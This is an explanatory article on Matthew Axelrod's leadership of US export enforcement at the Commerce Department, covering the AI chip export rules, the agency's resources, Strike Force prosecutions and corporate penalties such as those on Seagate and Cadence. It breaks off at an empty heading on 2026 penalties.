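# Matthew Axelrod and the enforcement of US AI chip export controls

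## The office Axelrod led, its powers and its size

Matthew Axelrod is an American lawyer who ran export enforcement at the US Commerce Department from December 2021 to January 2025. His office, Export Enforcement, is the policing side of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Ten months after he arrived, BIS restricted sales to China of AI chips, the advanced processors used to train and run AI models. His agents became responsible for catching people who broke those restrictions.

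Before he led the office, Axelrod spent over thirteen years at the Justice Department, according to *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn's announcement of his next job. As a prosecutor in Florida, he tried 19 felony cases before juries, and he later advised the Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General on the department's most sensitive matters. Since February 2025 he has been a partner at Gibson Dunn, where he co-chairs a practice that advises companies on sanctions and export rules and defends them in government investigations. Lawyers in that business gain when companies expect tough enforcement, which may influence what he has said about BIS since he left.

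### Who wrote the chip rules

Axelrod enforced the limits on AI chips that Export Administration, the other main side of BIS, set under its own assistant secretary, Thea Kendler. As Kendler told Congress in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), her staff identify the technologies that need protecting, write the policies and review licence applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments. In 2022 they reviewed 5,064 applications for China and denied or returned about 26% of them. Axelrod's office, Export Enforcement, acts when somebody ships without a licence, lies to get one or breaks its terms. When BIS announced a public briefing on the first chip rules, in *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), it named Kendler and the head of the agency, Alan Estevez, as the speakers. Questions about whether the thresholds were in the right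 place therefore mostly concern Kendler and Estevez.

The rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain chips for advanced computing and AI, or products containing them, and to send chips and other items for use in Chinese supercomputers. They also needed a licence to send China the tools essential to high-end chip production and items for building its own chipmaking equipment. A Chinese plant making advanced logic or memory chips could no longer receive any item under BIS jurisdiction without a licence, and Americans needed a licence to support such a plant. For logic chips, which do the computing, BIS set the threshold at the 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing.

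Ordinary export controls cover goods that leave the United States, but AI chips are often made elsewhere. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's, for example. BIS reached them through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. Such rules date from the Cold War, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. BIS had used one against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020. The rule can make a sale between two foreign companies an offence under US law, but the goods, the paperwork and the suspects may all be in places where US agents have no power to search or arrest.

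BIS also restricts exports through its Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive specified US items without a licence, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on the list, based on "specific and articulable facts" about a threat to US security or foreign policy. By December 2023 the list held over 700 Chinese parties. For 28 of them, active in supercomputing or advanced chips, the October 2022 rules added a foreign direct product rule. Axelrod's side of BIS helped to shape these controls by nominating parties for the list. In his last weeks in office, he said in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024) that over 900 parties from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere had been added in three years on his team's nomination. Because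 a new shell company would not be on the list, BIS tried listing addresses too, starting with 16 in Hong Kong and Turkey that housed hundreds of shell companies sending goods to Russia.

Kendler's side tightened the chip rules on 17 October 2023. It kept the performance threshold and added a second one for "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area, so that designers could not evade the first limit by reworking a chip. It stopped companies headquartered in China from buying controlled chips through subsidiaries and branches abroad, and required exporters to notify the government before certain sales of chips at or just below the limits. It extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment to 22 more countries under US arms embargoes.

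In January 2026 BIS loosened its rules on chip sales to China. It now reviews sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, on conditions it lists in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), while stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia has nonetheless stopped shipping the licensed chips, and Beijing is restricting their import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 16 November BIS tightened its rules with controls meant to keep Chinese companies from training AI on restricted chips in overseas data centres, and with new licence requirements for five countries where there is a high risk of diversion (goods being sent on to a buyer or country the rules do not permit), as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

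### Powers under the 2018 act

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which allows its agents to inspect a company's books, issue subpoenas, execute warrants, make arrests and run undercover operations. They can also look into a foreign buyer before BIS grants a licence and check on the goods after delivery.

Violators can face criminal penalties, administrative penalties or both. BIS needs Justice Department prosecutors to obtain a criminal conviction, but it can impose administrative penalties itself. These carry strict liability, so BIS does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules, though knowledge tends to raise the fine. The act caps a civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the seller in an illegal $10 million shipment could be fined up to $20 million. BIS can also deny export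 privileges, including to anyone convicted of smuggling, conspiracy, espionage or making false statements. Losing those privileges can hurt a company more than a fine if it depends on foreign sales.

BIS has more freedom to act than most federal agencies because it is almost entirely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and decide cases. It must still hold formal proceedings before it penalises anyone. Axelrod called his office's authorities "mighty".

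The subcommittee's staff, who worked for its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought BIS left much of this power unused. They faulted its fines and pointed out that it had not required chip companies' compliance programmes to contain particular safeguards or undergo regular outside review, though it could have. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the export control plans of four semiconductor-related companies. BIS officials replied that voluntary cooperation works better than a single rule for businesses as different as manufacturers and distributors. A shortage of staff partly explains why BIS reviewed only four companies, but not why it set no minimum requirements. Those would have taken comparatively little work to write, though that work would have fallen more to Kendler's side of BIS than to Axelrod's.

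### Too few people for too many exports

When Axelrod took over, the United States was exporting more than 32 million dual-use items a year, according to the 2021 figure he gave in a December 2024 speech to trade lawyers. He had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, so there were more than 200,000 exports for each agent. Licensing officers never see most of those shipments, since BIS receives only about 40,000 licence applications a year. Axelrod concluded that investigation alone could not protect the technology.

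BIS as a whole, including licensing, had a budget of $191 million. The subcommittee's staff found that funding for its core export control work had barely changed since 2010 after inflation, while licence applications doubled between 2012 and 2023. A former BIS official told House Foreign Affairs Committee staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there.

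BIS built its core computer systems in 2006 and had patched them since. When Senate staff examined them in August 2024, they found faults that affected basic investigative work. The licensing database could search for only one entity at a time, and some fields needed an exact match, so a search using "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". The system that held the agents' case files could not search the text of documents and did not accept Excel spreadsheets. To answer one query fully, several analysts would run overlapping searches and combine the results by hand. In 2022, BIS staff told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that they spent roughly 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. Officials put the cost of modernising the systems at $100 million, more than half of the agency's annual budget.

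Before Axelrod left, BIS and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, built the Commerce Screening System, which automatically compares every foreign party in a licence application with certain intelligence records. Staff had screened about 800 applications a year by hand, or 2% of the total. The system, which went live in October 2024, can screen all of them. In its first two months, BIS screened over 7,300 applications and found more than 420, close to 6%, that needed further review before a decision. The system clearly improves licensing but does less against smugglers, who do not apply for licences.

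### Priorities, profile and partnerships

To deal with the shortage, Axelrod gave his staff a plan on his first day with three parts: prioritised enforcement, profile and partnerships. Prioritised enforcement meant putting agents on the cases that mattered most to national security, because each investigation the office took on left it less able to pursue others. From fiscal year 2024, he measured whether agents were working on those cases. The office drew up internal lists of the technologies, end users and end uses that concerned it most, such as advanced semiconductors, foreign militaries and weapons programmes. Managers' annual performance plans then included a score for how well their cases and leads matched the lists. Within a year, the share of cases involving at least one priority rose from 70% to more than 85%, and the share of leads passed 95%.

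The figures deserve some credit, because managers respond to what goes into their reviews. But Axelrod's office chose the categories, which are broad enough to include Russian drone parts and Iranian missile components as well as AI chips. He gave no separate figure for AI chips. He also said the aim was to get agents to spend their time where it matters, but his percentages measure cases rather than time, so a small case counts as much as a two-year investigation.

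If agents cannot inspect most exports, exporters have to check their own, and Axelrod used publicity to encourage them to do so. He thought they would pay for better compliance once they believed that violations had consequences. He gave eighteen formal speeches, in places from Texas to Singapore, and his staff contacted nearly 6,000 companies in three years.

Axelrod used partnerships to draw on resources outside his office. The best known is the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which joins his agents with federal prosecutors and other investigators. Abroad, his office set up enforcement groups with the G7, with Japan and South Korea, and with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. He said governments had long coordinated their export rules but not their enforcement. At home, BIS and the Treasury gave banks a standard phrase to use when reporting a payment that looked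 like export evasion, though his small office still had to review the reports. According to Axelrod's testimony, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), BIS had reviewed over 500 of them by December 2023 and used nearly a fifth. A year later it had reviewed over 1,400 and used more than 160, or about 11%.

### Money and staff since Axelrod left

In private practice, Axelrod has repeatedly raised concerns about BIS's resources. In April 2025 he predicted that the Trump administration would pursue violators aggressively, but thought funding cuts and staff turnover made it less certain that BIS could do so, according to his firm, Gibson Dunn, in *Partner Matthew Axelrod Says BIS Will Continue to Pursue Companies* (2025). The next month he described a "tension" between officials who wanted tough enforcement and "a real focus on cost containment and budget", in remarks the firm quoted in *Partner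 Matthew Axelrod Interviewed About the Ties Between the Bureau of Industry* (2025). His practice benefits if clients take the threat of enforcement seriously, but his successors' own figures support his concern about resources.

The House's first spending bill for fiscal year 2026 would have raised the BIS budget from $191 million to $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, as Torres reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The enforcement unit receives $122 million of that and has 299 positions, including 25 officials overseas, as BIS's current head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). At the end of Axelrod's tenure, the unit had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, so its overseas staff has about doubled. Domestic growth is harder to judge because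 Kessler's figure of 299 counts budgeted positions, while Axelrod's figure of 190 counted agents and analysts at work.

Kessler still told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". He asked for $301 million and 669 positions in fiscal year 2027, with 65 officials overseas. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). That is more likely with large exporters than with smugglers, whose front companies seldom have much to collect. The same month, *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that BIS was also losing staff while its licensing work piled up.

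## Criminal cases and the Disruptive Technology Strike Force

On 16 February 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to work together on criminal cases involving advanced technology. Axelrod co-led it with Matthew Olsen, the Assistant Attorney General for national security. According to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, it aimed to keep critical technology away from hostile states such as China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. These technologies included supercomputing, AI, advanced manufacturing equipment and materials, quantum computing and biosciences.

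The Justice and Commerce Departments (2023) announced the Strike Force in February 2023, four months after the first AI chip rules. Axelrod gave Congress the same date, but in his December 2024 speech he put the launch in February 2022, which would have been eight months before the rules. That appears to be a slip.

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force started with 14 local teams, or cells, in 12 metropolitan regions, including San Jose, Los Angeles, Boston and Phoenix. Within a year it had added three more, in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia, to place teams near technology companies. Axelrod still gave the total as 17 in December 2024.

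### From a lead to an indictment

Each cell has a federal prosecutor and agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates cross-border crime. Analysts in Washington support the cells. Axelrod told the Senate Banking Committee in May 2023 that the cells use public, commercial and classified information. Companies also provide leads by reporting their own or others' violations, and banks by flagging suspicious payments. Axelrod said that month that one in three of the bank reports had been useful, though that share later fell.

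In one of the first cases, in Arizona, prosecutors alleged that two Russians living in Florida, Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin, took orders for aircraft parts from Russian airlines and lied to American suppliers about where the parts were going. They allegedly hid the customers behind intermediary companies and foreign bank accounts. In September 2022 the pair travelled to Arizona and tried to buy controlled brake systems. BIS and FBI agents in Phoenix investigated jointly, with help from colleagues in Boston and Miami, and both men were in custody by 11 May 2023.

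Axelrod also issued a temporary denial order, an emergency measure that cuts a party off from US exports. It covered both men, their Florida company, a Russian airline and a freight forwarder in the Maldives, as Axelrod later testified. An Arizona prosecutor would have struggled to bring the airline or the forwarder to court, but BIS could order American suppliers to stop dealing with them.

A case can also end with a nomination to the Entity List. Axelrod called the list "a licensing tool, not an enforcement one", though his office's nominations were often tied to his agents' investigations. The Strike Force nominated more than 20 parties for their roles in China's AI and quantum programmes. A listing requires no arrest or trial, so it is useful against companies in China, but it does not punish past shipments.

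### Why a crime is harder to prove than a violation

BIS can fine a company that broke the rules by mistake. But to convict someone under ECRA, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The standard is higher largely because a conviction can bring 20 years in prison. Export rules are also so technical that an honest exporter can misclassify a product or fail to recognise a front company. A fine can make that exporter more careful, but few people would want them imprisoned for the mistake.

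Investigators therefore look for evidence of concealment. The Justice Department quoted a message in which Nikolaos Bogonikolos, a Greek defence contractor accused of supplying Russian intelligence, allegedly described falsifying the paperwork: "I sign that the items are only for Netherlands". A supplier that believed such a statement did not commit a crime, though it might still owe a fine. When chips pass through several resellers, each can claim to have believed the next, and prosecutors have to show which of them knew the real destination.

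### What the case counts show

The Strike Force announced its first five cases, against six people, in May 2023. By May 2024 it had brought 16 indictments against 26 defendants, 14 of whom were charged over electronic components, including semiconductors, according to Axelrod. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Strike Force Cases Highlight Focus on National Security Priorities* dates another announcement, covering five cases, to 16 September 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the defendants in those cases included Postovoy, charged over microelectronics for Russia, and Song, charged over attempts to obtain confidential software by fraud.

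By December 2024 the total was 25 cases. Axelrod called this a 50% increase on the previous two years, which implies a starting point of about 17. The Strike Force accounted for roughly eight extra cases, and each cell brought fewer than one a year on average. The number is small compared with the volume of exports that BIS was trying to police, but these investigations are complicated, so a low number is not in itself a sign of failure.

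It is also hard to know how many of the cases the Strike Force caused. Axelrod said the government had been working on the first ones long before the Strike Force existed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says*. He thought it had contributed by helping prosecutors decide which cases to move to "the top of the pile". One of the five concerned Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer. Agents had searched his home in June 2018, almost five years before the announcement. The Justice Department named only the FBI as the investigating agency in that case and the Bogonikolos case, so the total does not measure what Axelrod's own agents produced either.

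The counts suggest that prosecutors gave export cases more attention. They don't show whether smuggling fell, because prosecutions could rise with either better policing or more crime. The mix of cases is more informative. The Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) describes 14 cases, which break down as follows.

| Destination | Cases | Goods or information involved |
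|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | Semiconductors and other electronics (5); military and dual-use equipment, including quantum cryptography components (1); aircraft parts (1) |
| China | 4 | Company software or design files that employees allegedly stole (3); accelerometers for aerospace and military systems (1) |
| Iran | 3 | Missile and drone components (1); graphite for weapons (1); aerospace and firefighting equipment (1) |

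All five semiconductor and electronics cases concerned Russia. The China cases were mostly about employees taking files, a different crime with different evidence. Axelrod told a semiconductor conference in May 2024 that no technology was a higher priority for his team than chips. The prosecutions reflected that priority, but they mainly involved chips used to guide missiles and drones rather than to train AI models.

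### Electronics for Russia and a chipmaking machine for China

Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen living in Hong Kong, used shell companies there to buy American microelectronics for customers in Russia. The goods were OLED micro-displays, tiny screens used in rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. He and his associates allegedly hid the destination from the American distributors. Prosecutors charged him with six counts in September 2023, and he received a three-year prison sentence in July 2024.

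Two networks in Brooklyn worked in a similar way. Nikolay Goltsev, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov and Kristina Puzyreva allegedly used two companies registered there to buy millions of dollars' worth of electronics for Russia. Some of the parts had the same make, model and part number as components investigators found in Russian weapons in Ukraine. A week after the arrests, BIS issued a temporary denial order against seven people and three companies. Puzyreva pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money in February 2024.

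In the other case, prosecutors accused the Brooklyn resident Nikolay Grigorev and two Russians of obtaining components for companies tied to the Russian military, including one in the supply chain for its drones. Axelrod said in May 2024 that a Brooklyn resident had just pleaded guilty to helping ship $250,000 worth of semiconductors and other components to such companies. He did not name the person, but the description fits Grigorev.

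The China case closest to the chip rules involved a machine for cutting silicon wafers, the thin discs on which chips are made. Lin Chen, a Chinese citizen, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to causing its illegal export to Chengdu GaStone, a company on the Entity List since 2014. She admitted knowing that GaStone could not receive the machine without a licence and arranging the sale in another Chinese company's name, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*. The offence carried up to 20 years in prison, and the court scheduled her sentencing for January 2025, the month Axelrod left.

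Chen's conviction is clear, but it is little evidence of how well BIS enforced the 2022 rules, because the sale took place in December 2015 and a grand jury indicted her in December 2020, a year before Axelrod took office. Agents arrested her in Chicago in 2024. Her co-defendant, Han Li, was believed to be in China, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme*.

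In another case from before the Strike Force, the California distributor Broad Tech Systems and its owner, Tao Jiang, pleaded guilty in January 2023 to conspiring to send chipmaking chemicals to a listed Chinese company that develops military electronics. These two cases at least concerned China's ability to make chips, which the October 2022 rules were also meant to limit.

### The Google trade-secrets case

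In the best-known AI prosecution of Axelrod's tenure, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 with stealing confidential information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Some of the material concerned Google's own chip designs, but the case did not involve exporting chips. Axelrod included the arrest in his December 2024 list of actions against Chinese procurement networks.

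Trade-secret law protects a company from having its information stolen. In the trade-secret case, Google was the victim and said it had cooperated with investigators. An export case usually concerns a sale that both buyer and seller wanted, so neither has much reason to report it. Prosecutors in the trade-secret case also did not have to prove that a chip had reached China or that sending it required a licence.

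Prosecutors did have to prove intent, which became the weak point in their case. A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. He ruled that the evidence did not show Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

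On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as the legal news service MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In another case from Axelrod's tenure, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology, received 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

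### No public AI chip case before 2025

The Justice Department's releases from before Axelrod left in January 2025 show no charges over AI chips sent to China. Axelrod did not mention any either when he went through his office's China cases in a December 2024 speech. Prosecutors may have had investigations under seal, but smugglers looking at the public record would not yet have seen anyone go to prison for breaking the October 2022 rules.

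Part of the explanation is how long cases take. Chen's took five years to go from sale to indictment and almost four more to reach a guilty plea. Two years and three months was a short time by comparison to detect a new kind of smuggling and prove who knew about it.

But the Russia cases moved much faster. The arrests came only eight months after the attempt to buy aircraft brakes in Arizona. Russia was a more urgent target after it invaded Ukraine, and a second task force, KleptoCapture, was already working on sanctions and export controls against it. Investigators could also trace parts from crashed drones and missiles back to American suppliers. Chips running in a Chinese data centre leave no comparable physical evidence. This probably made China cases harder to start, though the choice to put so much effort into Russia must have mattered too.

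Later charges suggest that there was smuggling to detect at the time. In August 2025 the Justice Department accused two people in California of illegal shipments that began in October 2022, the month the chip rules took effect. An indictment it announced in November 2025 covers alleged exports of Nvidia processors starting in September 2023. If the allegations are right, both schemes operated for more than a year while Axelrod was in charge.

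### The Strike Force after Axelrod

A month after leaving office, Axelrod said he expected this work to continue, though perhaps not under the same initiative, as Air Freight News reported in *Big fines coming for companies with export violations* (2025). It is unclear whether the Strike Force still operates under its own name in 2026. The Justice Department has archived its announcements of the Strike Force's first cases and first year, but this is weak evidence that the programme has ended, because the department also archived the notice of Chen's arrest, which did not mention the Strike Force.

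Prosecutions have continued, whether or not the Justice Department still uses the strike force's name. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling in a case involving AI technology, according to the department. In March 2026 the department charged three people with conspiring to sell Chinese buyers billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted AI chips. By comparison, the Brooklyn guilty plea that Axelrod had described to the chip industry two years earlier involved a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts.

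## Fines on companies and how they were set

Before BIS fines a company, BIS agents investigate, often by subpoenaing the company's records, and BIS then lists the alleged violations in a charging letter. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, a company has 30 days to answer and can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge provided by the Coast Guard. If the company does not answer, the judge may accept the charges as true, and the head of BIS may then impose the maximum penalty.

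The companies in the largest recent cases settled instead. In a settlement, BIS sends a proposed charging letter, negotiates with the company and issues an order with the agreed penalty. Settling lets the company avoid the risk of a harsher penalty and spares BIS a hearing that would occupy its small staff. Because these companies settled, no judge tested BIS's account of what they did.

The law caps the fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. By 2024, inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum, which sets the cap for small shipments, to $364,992. At that rate, a company that made ten illegal sales of $10,000 each could owe about $3.6 million. BIS can also deny a company's export rights but suspend the denial, enforcing it only if the company breaks the settlement.

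### Axelrod's changes to the incentives

In June 2022 BIS began publishing charging letters when it filed them, rather than after the case ended. Axelrod told Congress the aim was to show exporters sooner what BIS considered illegal. This also put pressure on the accused company, whose customers and investors could read the charges. In July 2022 BIS published its charging letter against Far East Cable, China's largest wire and cable maker, which it accused of delivering American equipment to Iran for the telecoms company ZTE.

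The change did not cover proposed letters. When the hard-drive maker Seagate revealed in October 2022 that it was disputing one, a Commerce Department spokesperson would not say whether BIS had sent it, as Export Compliance Daily reported.

Axelrod also ended settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the charges. From 30 June 2022, a company that wanted to settle had to admit what it had done. An admission gives other exporters a clearer warning and makes it harder for the company to claim that it paid the fine only to end a misunderstanding. The same policy called for higher fines in serious cases and non-monetary outcomes in lesser ones. In January 2024 Axelrod said he wanted to clear out "the underbrush" of small cases so his staff could concentrate on cases that deserved larger penalties.

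In an April 2023 memorandum, Axelrod announced that if a company knew of a significant possible violation and chose not to report it, BIS would count that against the company when setting the fine. BIS already reduced fines for companies that reported their own violations, but a company that kept quiet might never be fined. Axelrod also encouraged companies to report competitors. A tip that led to enforcement would count in a company's favour if the company later broke the rules itself. The weakness of this policy is that it could make some companies less keen to look for violations, since it penalised them for hiding what they knew.

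BIS wrote these changes into its regulations in 2024 and gave itself more discretion over the size of fines. This lets BIS punish serious cases more harshly, but makes it harder for a company to predict how much confessing will reduce its fine.

Axelrod said that by December 2024, significant self-disclosures had risen by nearly 70%, comparing the 18 months before the disclosure policy with the 18 months after it. He credited the policy and his office's higher profile. He did not give the underlying numbers, and BIS decides which disclosures are significant. If he counted from the April 2023 memorandum, the earlier period includes months before the Russia and AI chip restrictions took effect, when companies had fewer rules to break. BIS also announced its $300 million fine on Seagate the day after the memorandum, and the fine may have done as much as the policy to scare companies into reporting.

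### Seagate: $300 million for hard drives

Seagate sold Huawei hard disk drives, not chips, but the case tested the kind of foreign direct product rule that BIS later used for AI chips. From August 2020, a company needed a licence to supply Huawei with goods from a foreign plant if a major component of the plant was a product of specified US technology. Seagate's factories used a laser inspection machine that was a product of such technology. BIS counted any such machine as a major component if it was used at any stage of production, so the drives needed a licence.

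According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, Seagate wrongly thought that only the last stage of manufacturing counted under the rule. The world's two other hard-drive makers stopped selling to Huawei and said so publicly. Seagate became Huawei's only supplier, approved temporary credit lines for it totalling more than $1 billion, and moved some drives intended for an American customer to China. In January 2021 an equipment supplier warned Seagate in writing that its machines fell under the rule, but Seagate kept shipping until September.

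BIS counted 429 violations by Seagate, involving 7,420,496 drives worth about $1.105 billion. The legal maximum fine was at least twice that value, or about $2.21 billion. Seagate's $300 million fine was 27% of the sales and less than 14% of the maximum. BIS (2023) estimated that Seagate's net profit on the sales was below $150 million, which is less than half the fine.

A fine of twice the profit may not deter a company, because one that expects BIS to catch it less than half the time still gains on average by breaking the rule. BIS also let Seagate pay $15 million a quarter until July 2028, which lowers the fine's real cost. But the settlement included a suspended five-year denial order, a serious threat to a manufacturer with factories and customers around the world.

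### GlobalFoundries: $500,000 for a data-entry error

On 1 November 2024 BIS fined GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker based in Malta, New York, $500,000, according to MLex's *GlobalFoundries fined $500,000 by US export controls office* (2024). Between February 2021 and October 2022 the company had sent 74 shipments of silicon wafers, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging and testing company on the Entity List.

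GlobalFoundries had software that checked customers against the list. But when staff set up one customer's account, they entered the customer as the recipient instead of SJ Semiconductor, which received the goods on the customer's behalf. SJ Semiconductor's name appeared in the address field, which the software did not check. GlobalFoundries had correctly recorded SJ Semiconductor as the recipient for another customer, stopped those shipments and obtained a licence for them.

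Seagate's illegal sales were about 65 times larger than GlobalFoundries', which explains most of the difference between their fines. BIS fined Seagate 27% of its illegal sales and GlobalFoundries 3%. At Seagate's rate, GlobalFoundries would have owed about $4.6 million. Applying the formula to each of GlobalFoundries' 74 shipments gives a legal maximum of about $48.5 million, so its fine was about 1% of the maximum.

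BIS said that GlobalFoundries had earned a significant reduction by reporting the violations, cooperating and fixing the problem. The contrast with Seagate gave other companies a good reason to report mistakes. The case does not show that the April 2023 memorandum worked, because GlobalFoundries made its first disclosure ten days before Axelrod issued it.

### The Senate staff's criticism

In December 2024, Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that BIS fined companies too little. They cited Axelrod's statement in January that BIS was on the "cusp" of announcing larger penalties. Eleven months later, it had announced none. He had also compared export controls with the law against bribing foreign officials, which companies began to take more seriously after Siemens agreed to pay US authorities $800 million in 2008. The previous US record under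 that law was $44 million.

The staff left out Seagate, whose $300 million fine is hard to reconcile with their finding that BIS had "not imposed significant fines". They were right, though, that nothing comparable had followed. BIS penalties totalled only $16 million in 2024, according to Torres Trade Law. BIS officials told the staff that bigger fines were coming and that enforcement takes time. Axelrod gave a similar explanation after he left, saying he had hoped "some major investigations would resolve in 2024", Air Freight News reported.

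The staff's criticism about knowledge was stronger. Knowledge can raise a fine, and BIS's regulations define it broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The definition matters for chips because a seller can ignore obvious signs that a reseller is a front and later say nobody told it where the goods were going. But BIS officials admitted they had never brought a case on the "high probability" standard.

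The Seagate case supports the staff's view on this point. Seagate's competitors had stopped selling and a supplier had warned it, yet BIS charged all 429 violations under a provision that does not require knowledge. That made the case easier to prove, but BIS missed a chance to show other companies that they could not ignore such warnings.

The staff also had evidence for their complaint that BIS relied too heavily on voluntary compliance. They examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, and found that none had a compliance programme that fully met BIS's recommendations. BIS had not reviewed any of the four programmes since Russia invaded Ukraine. Its reviews were optional, and mostly small and medium-sized companies asked for them. BIS worried that the Senate's requests for records would discourage the four companies from cooperating,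 which the staff took as a sign that the agency had become too dependent on their goodwill.

The staff modeled the idea of outside reviews on the anti-money-laundering law, which requires some financial businesses to have them. The GlobalFoundries case supports the idea well, since a reviewer who compared the delivery addresses with the Entity List could have found the error. BIS did require audits of Seagate, but only after the company had shipped seven million drives.

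### The cases that outlasted Axelrod

One of the delayed investigations concerned Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 BIS fined it $95 million. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case, which brought the total penalties to more than $140 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Cadence's customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under another name, "Central South CAD Center". The address in its records did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus. Three months after the listing, an employee warned colleagues by email to be careful what they called the customer because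 the subject was "too sensitive". By September 2020, the subsidiary had made 56 illegal sales and loans worth $45.3 million, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*.

Of the 61 charges, 58 rested on Cadence having reason to know what was happening, which includes being aware that it was highly probable. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* describes this as a direct answer to the criticism from Congress. The criticism may have influenced how BIS framed the charges, but it did not start the case. BIS had subpoenaed Cadence in 2021, and settlement talks began in December 2024, the same month as the Senate staff's report. Almost all the violations came before Axelrod took office. Most of the investigation took place during his tenure, and his successors finished it six months after he left.

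The Applied Materials case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In September 2020 BIS told the company it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and in December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. Waiting for a licence could have put $1 billion of business a year at risk. Applied Materials instead partly assembled the machines in the United States, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC from there.

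Applied Materials reasoned that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods, according to the research company Kharon. That idea comes from tariff law and does not exist in US export rules. In February 2026, BIS announced in its *News and Updates* that it had fined Applied Materials about $252 million, which was twice the roughly $126 million in illegal shipments and the most the law allowed.

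Applied Materials made the shipments in 2021 and 2022, so some took place while Axelrod was in charge. Reuters had reported the investigation by 2023, and it remained open for a year after he left. Axelrod correctly predicted large fines, but his successors set the amount of this one. They fined Applied Materials at a much higher rate than he had fined Seagate, which would have owed over $2.2 billion at that rate.

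BIS brought the Cadence case over sales of design tools and the Applied Materials case over sales of manufacturing equipment, both to companies or institutions on the Entity List. Neither case was about selling AI chips. They show that BIS was willing to punish large American technology companies, but not how well it could trace chips through a chain of small resellers.

### Penalties in 2026

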